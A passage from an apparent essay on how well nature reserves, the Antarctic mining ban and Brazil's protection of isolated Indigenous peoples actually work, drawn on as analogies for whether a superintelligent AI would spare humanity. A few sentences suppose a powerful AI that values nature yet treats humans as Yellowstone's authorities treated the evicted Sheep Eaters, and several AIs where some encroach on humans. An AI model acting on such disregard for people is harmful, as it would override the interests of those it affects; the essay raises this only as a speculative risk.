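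Costa Rica is the classic case because its parks are famous and it lost a great deal of forest outside them. Andam, Ferraro and colleagues (2008), in *Measuring the effectiveness of protected area networks in reducing deforestation*, matched protected and unprotected forest there from 1960 to 1997. They estimated that people would have cleared about 10% of the protected forest if it had not been protected. Conventional methods overstated the avoided clearing by more than 65%. They found almost no sign that the parks had pushed clearing onto neighbouring land.

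This means about nine-tenths of the protected forest would have survived anyway, so Costa Rica gave up little by protecting it. It gave up more in some places than in others. EfD's *Mapping success in protecting forests* (2009), a policy brief on Costa Rica, reports that parks prevented the most clearing on flatter land near the capital and the national roads.

Joppa and Pfaff (2010), in *Global protected area impacts*, extended the method to all kinds of natural land in 147 countries. According to the summary of their results in *Forest Loss in Protected Areas and Intact Forest Landscapes*, matching reduced the apparent effect of protection in 80% of the countries, but protection still slowed the loss of natural land in 75%. In *Southeast Asian protected areas are effective in conserving forest cover*, matching lowered the estimates for Indonesia, Malaysia and Myanmar but raised them for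 Thailand, Vietnam and Cambodia, which suggests that those last three countries had placed more of their reserves where forest was more likely to be cleared.

### Forests, farmland and the European result

Most of this research concerns forests, because satellites have recorded tree cover for decades. In *A global-level assessment of the effectiveness of protected areas* (2019), Geldmann, Manica and colleagues tried to cover all other habitats as well. They examined 12,315 reserves in 152 countries using an index of human pressure that combines population density, lights at night and cropland. For each reserve, they compared the change in this index between 1995 and 2010 with the change on matched land outside.

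On average, the reserves had not slowed the growth of human pressure. They did better than matched land in North America, Australasia and the northern parts of Europe and Asia, but worse in tropical Africa, Latin America and South and South-East Asia. Cropland was the main problem. In sub-Saharan Africa and in semi-natural grassland, it expanded almost twice as fast inside reserves as on similar land outside. When Geldmann and colleagues looked only at forest reserves in the Brazilian Amazon, Madagascar and Sumatra, they got the same favourable result as earlier studies.

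The index doesn't cover hunting, invasive species or climate change. Farmers may also have moved into reserves because people had already taken the good land elsewhere. Even so, the study is a reason not to generalise from forests, because a savannah is easier to plough than a rainforest and so often costs more to protect.

Earle Grupp and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent test, partly because Europe has money, working courts and good records, so weak government is unlikely to explain failure. They divided the EU and several neighbouring countries into 117 million cells, each 300 metres across, and followed them by satellite from 1985 to 2019. Because governments created reserves at different times over those years, they could use staggered difference-in-differences, a stronger design than matching alone. For the reserves created in a given year, they compared the change in vegetation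 since just before protection with the change over the same period on similar unprotected land.

On average, protection had almost no effect on vegetation, even up to three decades after it began, and newer reserves did no better than older ones. It also had almost no effect on night lights, which indicate human activity. None of the five largest member states showed a clear benefit.

The table of ridges and valleys above shows why. Only 4% of the protected area combined strict rules with low pressure from development, so the rules there had little to prevent. About 54% was under higher pressure but had weak rules. Europe has protected a lot of valuable land rather than simply avoiding it, but in ways that let farmers and builders carry on much as before.

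Greenness is a crude measure of nature. A reserve that bans the shooting of a rare bird, or makes farmers mow their hay after the chicks have left, could succeed without changing how green the land looks from space. Earle Grupp and colleagues acknowledge this, but the limited species counts they could find showed no benefit either. *Role of protected areas in mitigating range loss and local extinctions* provides some encouraging evidence about animals. Places protected continuously since the 1970s lost 10.3% of their mammal species, while places that were never protected lost 20.7%.

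In a September 2026 review, *Earth observation and causal inference in assessing protected area effectiveness*, Papunen, Maeda and Eklund collected 275 analyses, most of which found some benefit. They cite a global estimate that about 71% of reserves prevent some forest loss, but that reserves together avoid only about 30% of the loss that would otherwise occur. Only 3% of the analyses covered non-forest ecosystems alone.

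These results mean that coverage is a bad measure of what humans have given up for nature. Protecting land is a sacrifice only if somebody wants to use it and the rules stop them. The flat forests near Costa Rica's capital meet both conditions, while most of Europe's protected land seems not to. A hopeful reader could reply that a superintelligence will also give up little by sparing humanity, so cheap land is the right precedent. That is partly right, but governments protect cheap land because doing so wins votes, attracts tourists and helps meet international targets. Anyone making the hopeful argument has to identify something that would similarly reward an AI.

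### Reserves that spared nature and removed people

People were living in Yellowstone when Congress made it a national park. The Tukudika, a Shoshone people whom settlers called Sheep Eaters, hunted bighorn sheep in its mountains, and the Crow, Bannock, Blackfeet and others came to hunt or collect obsidian for tools. In 1877 some of the Nez Perce crossed the park while fleeing from the army, and two tourists died in the encounters that followed. Philetus Norris, the park's superintendent, wanted Indigenous people out because they might frighten visitors away. By about 1880 the government had moved the last Sheep Eaters to reservations. Norris also helped spread the story that Indigenous people had always avoided Yellowstone because they feared the geysers.

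Later governments followed the example. The British administration of Tanganyika moved the Maasai out of the western Serengeti in 1959 to make a national park without residents. Uganda expelled the Batwa from the forests of Bwindi and Mgahinga in 1991 to protect mountain gorillas. Botswana moved San people out of the Central Kalahari Game Reserve in 1997 and 2002, citing wildlife conservation as one reason. Its High Court ruled in 2006 that the 2002 removals were unlawful, and in 2014 a diamond mine opened inside the reserve.

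Nobody knows how many people have lost their homes in this way. In 2001, Charles Geisler and Ragendra de Sousa estimated the number for Africa at between 0.9 million and 14.4 million. The range is so wide because they had to guess how many people had lived on each square kilometre of reserve.

In these cases the state showed restraint towards animals but used its power against people weaker than itself. Similarly, an AI could value life on Earth, even enough to give up resources for it, and still regard humans the way the Yellowstone authorities regarded the Sheep Eaters. Nature conservation is a precedent for sparing whatever the stronger party happens to value, which the weaker party doesn't get to choose.

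Conservationists reply that such evictions are mostly in the past. At the 2003 World Parks Congress in Durban, they called for an end to forced removal and for the return of land taken without consent. They also argue that reserves can help the people around them by bringing tourists or protecting water. Andam, Ferraro and Holland (2009) found support for this in Costa Rica. Communities near its older parks were much poorer than the national average in 2000, but they had started out poorer. When the researchers compared them with similar communities without protected land, protection seemed to have reduced poverty.

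That is good evidence against the claim that reserves generally make their neighbours poor. It is weaker evidence about evictions, because a survey of people living near a park leaves out those who had to leave. Costa Rica's booming tourism may also make it a favourable case. *Trade-offs between nature and people in Ethiopia's protected areas* reports that strict reserves reduced forest loss by 25% compared with matched land, but with trade-offs for local people's wellbeing. The conflict is likely to grow as governments try to protect 30% of the planet by 2030. Wyss Academy's *Billions in the balance* (2026) reports that the number of people affected depends entirely on how governments choose the land. The University of Edinburgh warns that many of the likely sites are inhabited, and that an Indigenous protected area would affect residents very differently from a strict national park.

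Evidence suggests that forests can survive with people living in them, which weakens the conservation case for removing those people. Papunen and colleagues report that in the Peruvian Amazon, Indigenous territories and state reserves both lost less forest than the unprotected landscape, although neither consistently did better than land under logging or mining concessions. They also cite a matched study of tropical forest fires, which found that reserves that allow some use, including Indigenous lands, were generally at least as effective against fire as strict ones.

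Geldmann and colleagues suggest that creating a reserve can backfire if it weakens residents' rights to the land. Residents then lose the authority to turn intruders away, and the government may have too few rangers to replace them. In Colombia, villages guard the rivers leading to the Yuri and Passé largely because the land is still theirs.

### The Antarctic mining ban

Each reserve discussed so far belongs to a single state, which can protect its own land without worrying that a rival will take it. Antarctica has no native population and no agreed owner. Seven countries claim parts of it, and the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 froze their claims.

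In 1988 the Antarctic Treaty states finished negotiating a convention that would have let companies mine in Antarctica under supervision. Australia and France refused to go ahead with it in 1989, and in 1991 the treaty states agreed in Madrid to ban mining instead. Article 7 of the Madrid Protocol, in force since 1998, prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research.

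The ban on mining in Antarctica has no time limit. Newspapers often write that it ends in 2048, which Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* calls a common misconception. Until 2048, every state with a vote under the treaty must agree to any change to the ban. After that, any of them can call a conference to review the protocol. ASOC's *The Antarctic Treaty*, by a coalition of environmental groups, explains that the conference could adopt changes by a three-quarters majority, but all 26 of the original voting states would have to accept a change before it took effect. Binding rules on mining would also have to be in place first. However, if a conference adopts a change that has not taken effect within three years, a dissatisfied state may leave the protocol two years after giving notice.

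So far the ban has cost these states almost nothing. A geologist estimated in 2018 that Antarctic oil would be profitable only at prices above $200 a barrel, and the highest price ever was about $150, in 2008. In 2020 a Russian firm announced that it had found more than 500 billion barrels of potential oil and gas in the Southern Ocean, according to *The Structural Barriers to Resource Extraction in Antarctica*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington research institute. At $100 a barrel, that would be worth $50 trillion, but on the geologist's estimate a company selling at that price would lose around $100 on every barrel.

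The cost is high because of the physical conditions. Ice up to three miles thick covers more than 98% of the land. Sea ice closes much of the surrounding ocean for part of the year, icebergs larger than cities drift through the rest, and a company would have to build its own port, airport and hospital. CSIS considers these obstacles far more important than the law. A less obvious drawback of the ban is that it stops companies from exploring, so nobody can be sure that there isn't a deposit somewhere that would be profitable to mine.

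The ban's value as a precedent lies more in how rivals have kept it. A state that leaves oil in the ground usually has to worry that another will pump it. In Antarctica, each treaty state can inspect any other's stations without notice, and because there are no property rights, a company could not stop competitors from drilling beside it. The motive was partly to avoid a quarrel. CSIS traces American opposition to mining to the Nixon administration, which wanted to prevent competition in the region. Penguins and seals benefit from that policy regardless of whether American officials cared about them.

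States would find it much harder to refrain from extracting Antarctic resources if extraction became cheap. The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25* notes that Russia, China and Belarus have spoken publicly of a future interest in these resources. The treaty states reaffirmed the ban in Helsinki in 2023, but Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* points out that their declaration is not binding.

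These governments allow fishing in the same ocean, which gives some idea of what they do when there is money to be made. A separate agreement sets catch limits for krill, the small crustaceans that whales, seals and penguins eat and that companies sell as fish feed and food supplements. Russia and China have for years blocked proposals for several large marine reserves there. In 2025 the krill fleet reached its limit of 620,000 tonnes in the main fishing area for the first time, and the season closed early.

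## Encroachment by loggers, miners and other outsiders

Encroachment means that outsiders enter a territory or use its resources while it is still legally protected. It can happen even under a sincere government with strict laws, because the government made the promise but other people have to keep it. Governments can police the Antarctic krill fleet fairly easily, because its ships are few, large and licensed. But an Amazonian territory may have thousands of people living within reach of it, and any of them could walk or paddle in.

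### When entering pays

A crew that cares only about money will enter a closed territory when

*V* > *c* + *pF*,

where *V* is the value of the timber, gold or land it can take, *c* is the cost of getting in and working there, *p* is the chance that the authorities catch it, and *F* is the penalty, including any equipment it loses.

Suppose a crew of gold miners is planning one season, with all sums in thousands of dollars. The crew could sell the gold for 100, and would spend 70 on fuel, food and transport. It also has a 20% chance of getting caught, which would cost it 200. Its expected cost is therefore 70 + 0.2 × 200 = 110, which is more than the gold would bring in, so the crew stays at home. The table varies one factor at a time.

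| Illustrative case | *V* | *c* | *p* | *F* | *c* + *pF* | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 70 | 20% | 200 | 110 | Stays out |
| Gold price rises by 30% | 130 | 70 | 20% | 200 | 110 | Enters |
| New road nearby | 100 | 50 | 20% | 200 | 90 | Enters |
| Guard post closes | 100 | 70 | 10% | 200 | 90 | Enters |

The crew breaks even when *p* equals (*V* − *c*)/*F*. At the start this is 30/200, or 15%, so catching one crew in five is enough. After the price rise it is 60/200, or 30%. The price of gold has risen by less than a third, but the required chance of capture has doubled because the crew's profit before penalties has doubled. If the road opens as well, the guards need to catch 40% of crews.

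A government could raise the penalty instead, but a poor crew can't pay a large fine, and the dredge's owner may live in a distant town. Brazilian inspectors often burn dredges and excavators where they find them, which costs the owner money immediately.

Gold mining in the Brazilian Amazon has grown roughly as one would expect from this sum. *Gold mining expands fastest on Indigenous lands in Brazil's Amazon* (Sá Pessoa, 2026) reports figures from the Amazon Environmental Research Institute (IPAM), a Brazilian non-profit. On Indigenous lands, the area affected by mining was 24 times as large in 2024 as in 1985. It grew nearly sevenfold between 2016 and 2024, so it had only about tripled or quadrupled in the three decades before that. Sá Pessoa attributes the latest rush to record gold prices, as investors look for safe assets.

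Rising gold prices only partly explain the growth in illegal mining. The price of gold rose about 40% between 2018 and 2021, while the area of illegal mining in Indigenous territories doubled, according to *Malaria in areas under mining activity in the Amazon*. Over the same years, President Bolsonaro said publicly that Indigenous lands should be open to mining. *Investigating the Yanomami malaria outbreak puzzle* (2024) describes it as well established that his rhetoric encouraged illegal miners. Miners act on the risk they expect, so a president can lower their estimate of *p* without closing a guard post or changing a law. Because gold prices rose while Bolsonaro was promoting mining, these figures can't separate the two effects.

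Illegal gold would be worth much less if buyers could recognise it. Sordi's *What Is the True Cost of Gold?*, an article for the campaign group Greenpeace, describes how gold from the Amazon can enter legal supply chains and reach world markets. Jewellers can therefore unknowingly help to pay for more dredging.

### Why a few intruders are enough

Most people who live near a closed territory never enter it. Suppose that 1,000 people live within reach, and that each has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of going in during a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody enters that year is

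0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

The chance that nobody enters for ten years is about 1 in 22,000. Even if each person's yearly chance of entering were ten times smaller, it would be only 37%. Real people don't decide independently. They travel in crews, which means fewer separate entries, but a jump in the gold price tempts all of them in the same year.

If 1% of loggers ignore the law, they may take about 1% of the timber, and most of the forest will survive. The harm to an isolated people is not proportional to the number of intruders, because one logger with flu can start an epidemic. A rule that 99% of outsiders obey may therefore protect the forest but still be disastrous for the people living in it.

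Miners can also infect people they never meet, because some arrive with malaria and their flooded pits breed mosquitoes that can spread it. *Malaria in areas under mining activity in the Amazon* reports that Indigenous areas accounted for 30% of locally transmitted malaria cases in Brazil in 2022.

Other people's restraint can even make entry more profitable. When most fishermen keep out of a protected lake, its fish grow larger and more numerous while stocks outside run down. The few who go in then catch more for the same effort, and their gain increases as the protected stock grows.

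If several powerful AIs existed, humanity would face a similar problem. Even if most of them wanted people left alone, they would have to stop the rest, and states find keeping outsiders away the hardest part of protecting isolated peoples.

### Guarding the Javari Valley

The Javari Valley territory covers about 85,400 square kilometres. A circle has the shortest border for its area, and a circle of that size would have a border of

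2√(π × 85,400) ≈ 1,040 kilometres.

The real border is longer because it winds along rivers. Funai has had about four bases there in recent years, so each would have at least 260 kilometres to cover. A fifth base would reduce this to about 210.

The division somewhat overstates the difficulty of the job, since dense forest stops most people and a base at a river mouth can cover everything upstream. But the Javari river forms the border with Peru, and someone on the Peruvian bank can cross at almost any point. Breaking up a territory would make it much harder to guard because there would be more border. This was one danger of Funai's 1988 proposal to split the Yanomami land into nineteen pieces. Nineteen equal circles have about 4.4 times as much border as one circle of the same total area.

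The valley is also a cocaine route. Illegal fishermen there fish for pirarucu, a very large river fish that they can sell across the border. Police say that drug traffickers finance some of the fishing to launder money. The traffickers may therefore be willing to fund trips that cost more than the catch sells for.

Bruno Pereira ran Funai's unit for isolated and recently contacted peoples from 2018 until October 2019, when the government removed him after pressure from farming interests. He then worked with Univaja, the union of the valley's Indigenous peoples, and helped train its patrols and equip them with drones and computers. On 5 June 2022, he and Dom Phillips, a British journalist, disappeared while travelling in the valley. Both men had received threats. Police found their bodies on 15 June after a local fisherman confessed. Both had died of gunshot wounds. Federal police concluded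 that the killers' motive was Pereira's work against illegal activity in the territory.

The case has moved slowly. Courts ordered a jury trial for two of the men accused of the shooting, including the fisherman who had confessed. In June 2026 a federal court sent the alleged organiser to a jury as well, on charges of double murder and hiding the bodies. Crítica's *Caso Bruno e Dom* (2026) names him as Rubens Villar Coelho, known as "Colômbia", while Il Post's *Sarà processato in Brasile il presunto mandante degli omicidi di Dom Phillips* (2026) calls him Ruben Dario da Silva Villar. The defence could still appeal, and the court could not set a trial date until the time for appeals had run out. The same week, the government apologised for attacks on the two men, under a commitment to the Organization of American States, according to Imirante's *Governo pede desculpas por ataques a Dom Phillips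 e Bruno Pereira* (2026).

The murders expose a weakness in the formula. Intruders can lower their chance of capture by bribing, frightening or killing the guards, but the formula treats that chance as something the state decides. In 2019 a gunman had already killed Maxciel Pereira dos Santos, who had worked at one of Funai's bases in the valley. A four-year wait for a trial date also makes the penalty for killing a guard look distant and uncertain.

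By several accounts, the valley is no safer now. Combate Racismo Ambiental's *Quatro anos após assassinatos de Bruno e Dom* (2026) reports local leaders' complaints that the staff who guard the territory have been left without support. Combate Racismo Ambiental's *Vale do Javari* (2026), an article by IPAM, describes the territory as surrounded by organised crime, and Rossini's *Sobrevivência de povos isolados na Amazônia depende de novas estratégias* (2026) covers research that found illegal activity advancing quickly there. In September 2026 federal prosecutors opened an inquiry into unauthorised entries. According to Santos's *Entradas sem autorização no Vale do Javari expõem Marubo a riscos sanitários* (2026), they are examining the risk of disease, religious pressure on the Marubo (one of the valley's contacted peoples), and possible threats to isolated groups.

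Sometimes an official responsible for protecting isolated people sides with the intruders. In June 2021 Henry Charlles Lima da Silva, then regional coordinator in the Javari Valley for Funai, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, was recorded speaking to some Marubo during a food delivery. Prosecutors said he had encouraged violence against the isolated people nearby. Crítica's *Ex-coordenador da Funai é condenado a pagar R$ 100 mil* (2026) reports that a federal court ordered him to pay 100,000 reais in damages, more than five years after the recording.

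### How many isolated peoples face intruders

Survival International has produced the only worldwide ranking of these threats. Its 2025 survey found that all 196 peoples and groups faced at least one threat, and that some kind of resource extraction threatened 96% of them.

| Threat | Share of isolated peoples and groups |
|---|---|
| Logging | Nearly 65% |
| Mining | More than 40% |
| Drug traffickers | More than 30% |
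| Agribusiness | More than 20% |
| Government infrastructure | At least 38 groups, or about 19% |
| Missionaries | More than one in six |

The shares add up to far more than 100% because many groups face several threats at once, and one often leads to another, as when miners or ranchers use a track that loggers cut. The ranking is based on how many groups each threat reaches and shows little about how badly it affects them, since a missionary landing could kill more people than a distant sawmill.

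Survival International also forecasts that almost half of the groups, more than 90, could be wiped out within ten years if present activities continue. In one place it says these groups "could" disappear and in another that they "will". Its researchers left groups in West Papua and parts of the Colombian Amazon out of the percentages because they couldn't assess conditions there. For the rest, they drew on field visits, interviews with Indigenous neighbours and specialists, government records and partner organisations. These are sensible ways to identify groups in danger, but the note on method includes no rule for predicting from a list of threats whether a group will be wiped out within ten years.

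The organisation has campaigned for isolated peoples since 1969 and calls the survey "part of that fight". A campaigner has an obvious reason to prefer an alarming number, but the survey shouldn't be dismissed for that, since few others have such good contacts. Daniel Aristizabal, secretary of an international working group on isolated peoples, told Mongabay (*Report urges full protection of world’s 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples*, 2025) that he lacked the information to endorse the forecast, though he agreed that the world was at a tipping point.

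The forecast loss of 90 groups in ten years would average nine a year. Darcy Ribeiro counted 87 disappearances in Brazil between 1900 and 1957, or about one and a half a year. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different areas and define a group differently, but the forecast implies a faster loss than in one of the worst periods on record. Survival International itself points out that people who expected no isolated peoples to remain in the twenty-first century were wrong. I treat the forecast as a list of groups in serious danger and put little weight on the date.

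Satellite studies give a more hopeful picture of some groups. Kesler and Walker (2015), in *Geographic Distribution of Isolated Indigenous Societies in Amazonia*, located 28 isolated villages in four Brazilian states, all inside Indigenous territories and 16 of them in the Javari region. They estimated that 27 of these villages held about 1,740 people in total, by measuring the clearings around them and multiplying the area by 9.09 people per hectare, a density from earlier work. Half of the 27 had an estimated 35 people or fewer.

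Kesler and Walker then used a model to find other places that resembled the village sites. The most likely places were at moderate elevations, about 26 kilometres or more from the larger streams and around 156 kilometres from the nearest road or trail. The model rated some 266,500 square kilometres of forest at least as suitable as the lowest-rated known site, and Indigenous territories covered only 49.6% of that area.

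The unprotected half may not be inhabited, and some of it may have other legal protection. Every known village lay inside a territory, but this does not show that all isolated groups are protected. Kesler and Walker started from places Funai had reported, and Funai tries to close land where it finds people. A group that nobody has found is missing from both the sample and the map of protected land.

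*Remote sensing evidence for population growth of isolated indigenous societies in Amazonia* (2023) reported that isolated populations were growing. This fits the view that leaving them alone works, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that isolated groups are dying out everywhere. But the groups that satellites can track live mostly in remote, relatively well-protected headwaters. Satellites would miss nomads such as the Awá, who live in heavily logged Maranhão. The paper also cites the history of illegal incursions and the constant possibility of an epidemic as reasons to doubt that the no-contact policy can last.

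Intruders have been moving deeper into Indigenous territories in the Brazilian Amazon. *Brazilian Amazon indigenous territories under deforestation pressure* (Silva-Junior et al., 2023) compared forest clearing inside these territories in 2013–2018 and 2019–2021. In the average territory, clearing rose from 0.50 to 1.45 square kilometres a year, an increase of 195%. The average distance between the clearings and the territory's border grew from 6.8 to 8.9 kilometres. Territories still lost less forest than the land outside, but people who have retreated to the middle are less safe when intruders come two kilometres farther in.

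### Human pressure inside nature reserves

Nature reserves have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Human Pressures in Protected Areas*, Jones, Venter and colleagues (2018) laid the boundaries of the world's reserves over a map of human pressure. The map combined buildings, intensive farming, pasture, population density, night lights, roads, railways and navigable waterways, according to One Earth's *One third of the world’s protected areas are threatened*. They found intense pressure on 6 million square kilometres, or 32.8% of all protected land. Another 42% had no measurable pressure, and about a quarter fell in between.

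Human pressure has increased since 1992, the year of the Convention on Biological Diversity, in 55% of the reserves that governments had created before then. It increased least in large reserves with strict rules. The rules may explain this, but so may the steep, remote land where governments tend to put such reserves.

Jones and colleagues list roads, mines, industrial logging, farms and whole towns inside reserves in *Despite protective status, one third of the world's nature reserves* (World Economic Forum, 2018). Many of these are legal. The 32.8% figure overcounts encroachment because it includes places such as villages in category V landscapes, even though those reserves exist partly to preserve the villages. It also omits poachers and loggers who take single trees under the canopy, because neither appears on a map of roads and fields.

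Pressure can also grow without anyone breaking a rule. *Forests in protected areas worldwide face increased thermal pressure from urbanization* (2026) reports that built-up land moved closer to more than 95% of the reserves that existed before 1990, and that the average distance shrank by over a third by 2018. A reserve that was a week's journey from the nearest sawmill when the government drew its boundary may now be an afternoon's drive away, which would make *c* far lower even though the boundary hasn't moved.

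### What has kept intruders out

A large police operation can clear intruders from a territory quickly. In early 2023 the Brazilian government began expelling an estimated 20,000 miners from Yanomami land. Many returned when the armed forces reduced their support later that year, and the government had to set up a permanent command office in the region in 2024.

In November 2026 the National Force, a federal police reserve, returned to Ituna-Itatá to support Funai for 180 days, after inspectors found invaders and clandestine roads there (Revista Amazônia's *Força Nacional volta à Terra Indígena Ituna-Itatá, no Pará* (2026)). Officials under Bolsonaro had tried to open the same area to ranchers. Six months is long enough to ruin a miner's season, but a land grabber who hopes to own a ranch in ten years can wait until the force leaves.

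Since 2004 Brazil's space research institute has sent inspectors frequent satellite alerts of new clearings, so they no longer have to search at random. An alert raises the chance of catching intruders only if a team can reach the place before they leave. Clouds hide some clearings, and the alerts can miss miners on a river dredge, who may not cut any trees. Alerts also come late for isolated people, because by the time a clearing is visible from space, a crew has been in the forest for days and may already have spread disease.

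*Indigenous patrols.* In the Arariboia territory, the Guajajara Guardians patrol the forest their people share with the isolated Awá. They look for loggers' tracks and camps, destroy what they find and report intruders to the authorities. The Uru Eu Wau Wau have a similar group in Rondônia, and Univaja's teams continue the work Pereira supported. Neighbours of the Mashco Piro in Peru and of the Hongana Manyawa in Indonesia also keep watch or raise the alarm.

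Like the villages that guard the rivers in Colombia, these patrols have local knowledge and stay when governments change. They can catch more intruders than a government post for the same money, though they usually can't arrest anyone and depend on the police to enforce penalties. There are few reliable measurements of how much logging they prevent. Loggers were still active in Arariboia when the Awá came out to ask for food in November 2026. *As florestas já não protegem os povos isolados?* (Pinto de Melo, 2026) interprets this encounter as a sign that forests no longer shelter isolated peoples.

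The guardians also take most of the risk. Loggers shot Paulo Paulino Guajajara dead in an ambush in Arariboia in 2019, and Survival International lists two more Guajajara, Zezico and Janildo, among its allies who have died in this work. A state that relies on unpaid villagers to enforce its promise shifts much of the burden onto people who gained nothing when the promise was broken.

In 2024, men from the isolated Mashco Piro people killed at least two loggers with arrows in south-eastern Peru. Fear of such attacks helps deter intruders, even in places that no patrol reaches. But a logger with a gun may shoot first, and relatives of the dead loggers may come back for revenge, often without anyone outside hearing of it. In PBS's *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade*, Fiona Watson of Survival International says these are "silent genocides",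 with no journalists present.

Isolated people have also attacked those trying to protect them. Rieli Franciscato spent decades protecting isolated groups for Funai and led its protection front in the Uru Eu Wau Wau territory. In September 2020, some isolated people appeared near a farming settlement at the edge of the forest, and Franciscato went to locate them and prevent a clash. They had no way of telling him from the people he was trying to keep out, and one of them killed him with an arrow to the chest.

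## When governments withdraw protection

Loggers who enter a closed territory are breaking the law, and the government can send police after them. But sometimes the government itself wants the land opened. It can weaken the protection in several ways, few of which require repealing a law.

| What the government does | Who has to act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lets a temporary order run out | Nobody | Jacareúba-Katawixi, Brazil, 2021 |
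| Cuts staff | A minister or budget office | Funai's closed bases, Brazil, 2017 |
| Adds or uses an exception | Usually the legislature | Oil drilling in Yasuní, Ecuador, 2013 |
| Redraws a boundary | The executive or the legislature | Great Nicobar, India |
| Denies that the protected group exists | Officials who judge the evidence | Ituna-Itatá, Brazil, 2021–22 |
| Repeals the protection | The legislature or the head of government | Soviet strict reserves, 1951 |

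When a government proposes a repeal, opponents can fight its text and the vote on it. The methods in the first two rows attract much less attention, because nothing visible happens when an order expires or a guard's post goes unfilled.

### Letting orders run out

Jair Bolsonaro became president of Brazil in January 2019 after promising not to demarcate another centimetre of Indigenous land, and he demarcated none in four years. He argued that a small population already held too much land with valuable minerals beneath it, and that Indigenous people wanted to live like other Brazilians. His government put a former missionary in charge of Funai's unit for isolated peoples but left the no-contact policy formally in force.

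A hostile government could end use restrictions, the temporary orders that close land to outsiders, more easily than permanent demarcations, because it only had to let them expire. Four territories depended on such orders, and Brasil de Fato reported that Funai was delaying their renewal or making it difficult. The order for Jacareúba-Katawixi, in Amazonas state, expired in December 2021, and the land went without one for about a year. A court set a fine of 500 reais (about $100) a day for failing to renew the Piripkura order. Elias Bigio, who ran the isolated-peoples unit from 2006 to 2011, pointed out that the fine would start only once Funai had received formal notice, and he didn't know whether it had.

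Funai also shortened the orders. It renewed the Piripkura order in September 2021 for six months, when two or three years had been usual. Suppose that each renewal has a 90% chance of going through. Over 12 years, an order lasting three years needs four renewals, and the chance that all of them succeed is

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%.

An order lasting six months needs 24, and the chance falls to

0.9²⁴ ≈ 8%.

The real chances vary with the government of the day, but a shorter order always gives opponents more opportunities.

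A study of 44 Amazon territories with isolated peoples, reported by Instituto Humanitas Unisinos (2023), rated 12 at high or very high risk and singled out four as critical. Those four were the ones that depended on temporary orders. The orders may not fully explain the risk, because Funai uses them where its evidence is incomplete and where outsiders often already want the land.

### Ituna-Itatá

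Ituna-Itatá covers 142,402 hectares of Pará, a little less than Greater London. Officials came across signs of an isolated group there while planning the Belo Monte dam, the largest in the Amazon, and named the group Igarapé Ipiaçava. Funai closed the land in January 2011. The closure was a condition of the dam's licence, according to *Relatório Técnico sobre Desmatamento e Invasões na Terra Indígena Ituna-Itatá* (Oviedo, Santos and Abad, 2022), a report for the non-profit Instituto Socioambiental. The dam then brought in workers and drove up rural land prices, which made the closed forest more attractive to invaders.

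Most of those invaders wanted to own the land. Mongabay's *Despite restrictions, forest loss continues on Ituna land home to isolated people* (2026) describes how they form associations, divide the forest into plots and clear some of it to show possession. They then record the plots in a state land registry that accepts whatever an applicant declares. An entry does not grant title, but its holder can later use it in court. By early 2022, 222 entries covered nearly 94% of the territory. Staff of the Instituto Socioambiental who flew over in March 2018 saw fresh clearings and rough camps, but no corrals or cattle troughs.

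Unlike a logger, who can profit from a closed forest and leave, a land grabber profits only if the government eventually gives up, so any sign that it might makes invasion more attractive. Oviedo and colleagues found that clearing rose in most of the years when an order was about to expire. This is weak evidence by itself, because there were only a few expiry dates and one fell in Bolsonaro's first month. But it fits what happened in September and October 2021, when invaders cleared more than 1,000 hectares with the order due to expire the following January, according to Instituto Socioambiental's *Desmatamento dispara em Ituna-Itatá, terra indígena com presença de isolados no Pará* (2021).

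| Period | Forest lost (hectares) | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2018 | about 3,400 | – |
| 2019–2021 | about 18,700 | about 6,200 |
| 2022–2025 | 2,211 | about 550 |
| 2025 alone | 10 | 10 |

The first two rows come from Brazil's space agency, whose years run from August to July, and the others from Global Forest Watch, which measures tree loss differently. These differences are far too small to explain the drop. By July 2021 the territory had lost 15.5% of its area. A 2019 study had estimated that, with weak enforcement, it could lose 1,599 hectares by 2039, but invaders cleared almost twelve times that much in three years.

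Forest loss also rose across Indigenous territories with records of isolated groups, from an average of 582 hectares a year between 2009 and 2018 to about 9,270 a year under Bolsonaro. In 2019, Ituna-Itatá lost more forest than any other Indigenous land in the country. Yet in a Datafolha poll that year, 93% of Brazilians supported policies to guarantee the survival of isolated peoples.

As the order neared its end, some officials argued there was nobody to protect. In November 2021 Geovanio Pantoja, who became acting head of the isolated-peoples unit two months later, wrote an opinion disputing the signs that Funai's field staff had collected. Repórter Brasil obtained the documents, and Brasil de Fato published the story. Funai's *Informação Técnica*, from January 2022, added that satellite images going back to 1987 showed no clearings made by isolated people.

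The images prove little, because satellites miss nomadic groups that plant no gardens. The invaders were also clearing the forest, which destroyed the old shelters and honey trees that Funai's trackers needed as evidence of a group.

Federal prosecutors went to court, and a judge ordered Funai to renew the restriction. In February 2022 the agency renewed it for six months, which Instituto Socioambiental's *Fique Sabendo* (2022) criticized as too short for an operation to remove the invaders. Removal began only in 2023, under a new president. Funai has kept a base there since, and in June 2025 it extended the restriction again. Forest loss had almost stopped by then. Cleiton Gabriel, who coordinates the local protection front, told Mongabay in 2026 that invaders had made only minor attempts since the operation, which agents had quickly contained. Even so, the government sent the National Force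 back to the territory that November, according to Revista Amazônia.

### Two orders from the Supreme Court

While Bolsonaro was in office, Indigenous organisations twice went to Brazil's Supreme Court to force the government to protect isolated peoples. Both cases were ADPFs, in which the court can order the state to stop violating a basic principle of the constitution.

APIB, the national federation of Indigenous organisations, brought ADPF 709 with several political parties in mid-2020. Justice Luís Roberto Barroso ordered a Covid-19 plan for all Indigenous peoples, in addition to the health barriers and situation room for isolated and recently contacted peoples. He also required the health service to treat Indigenous people whose land was not yet ratified. He declined to order the immediate removal of invaders because a large police operation could spread the virus and lead to violence.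 Instead, he told the government to plan how to contain them, and he rejected its first plans as inadequate. The case later grew to cover removals from seven territories, including Arariboia, where the isolated Awá live. The removal operation there did not start until 2025.

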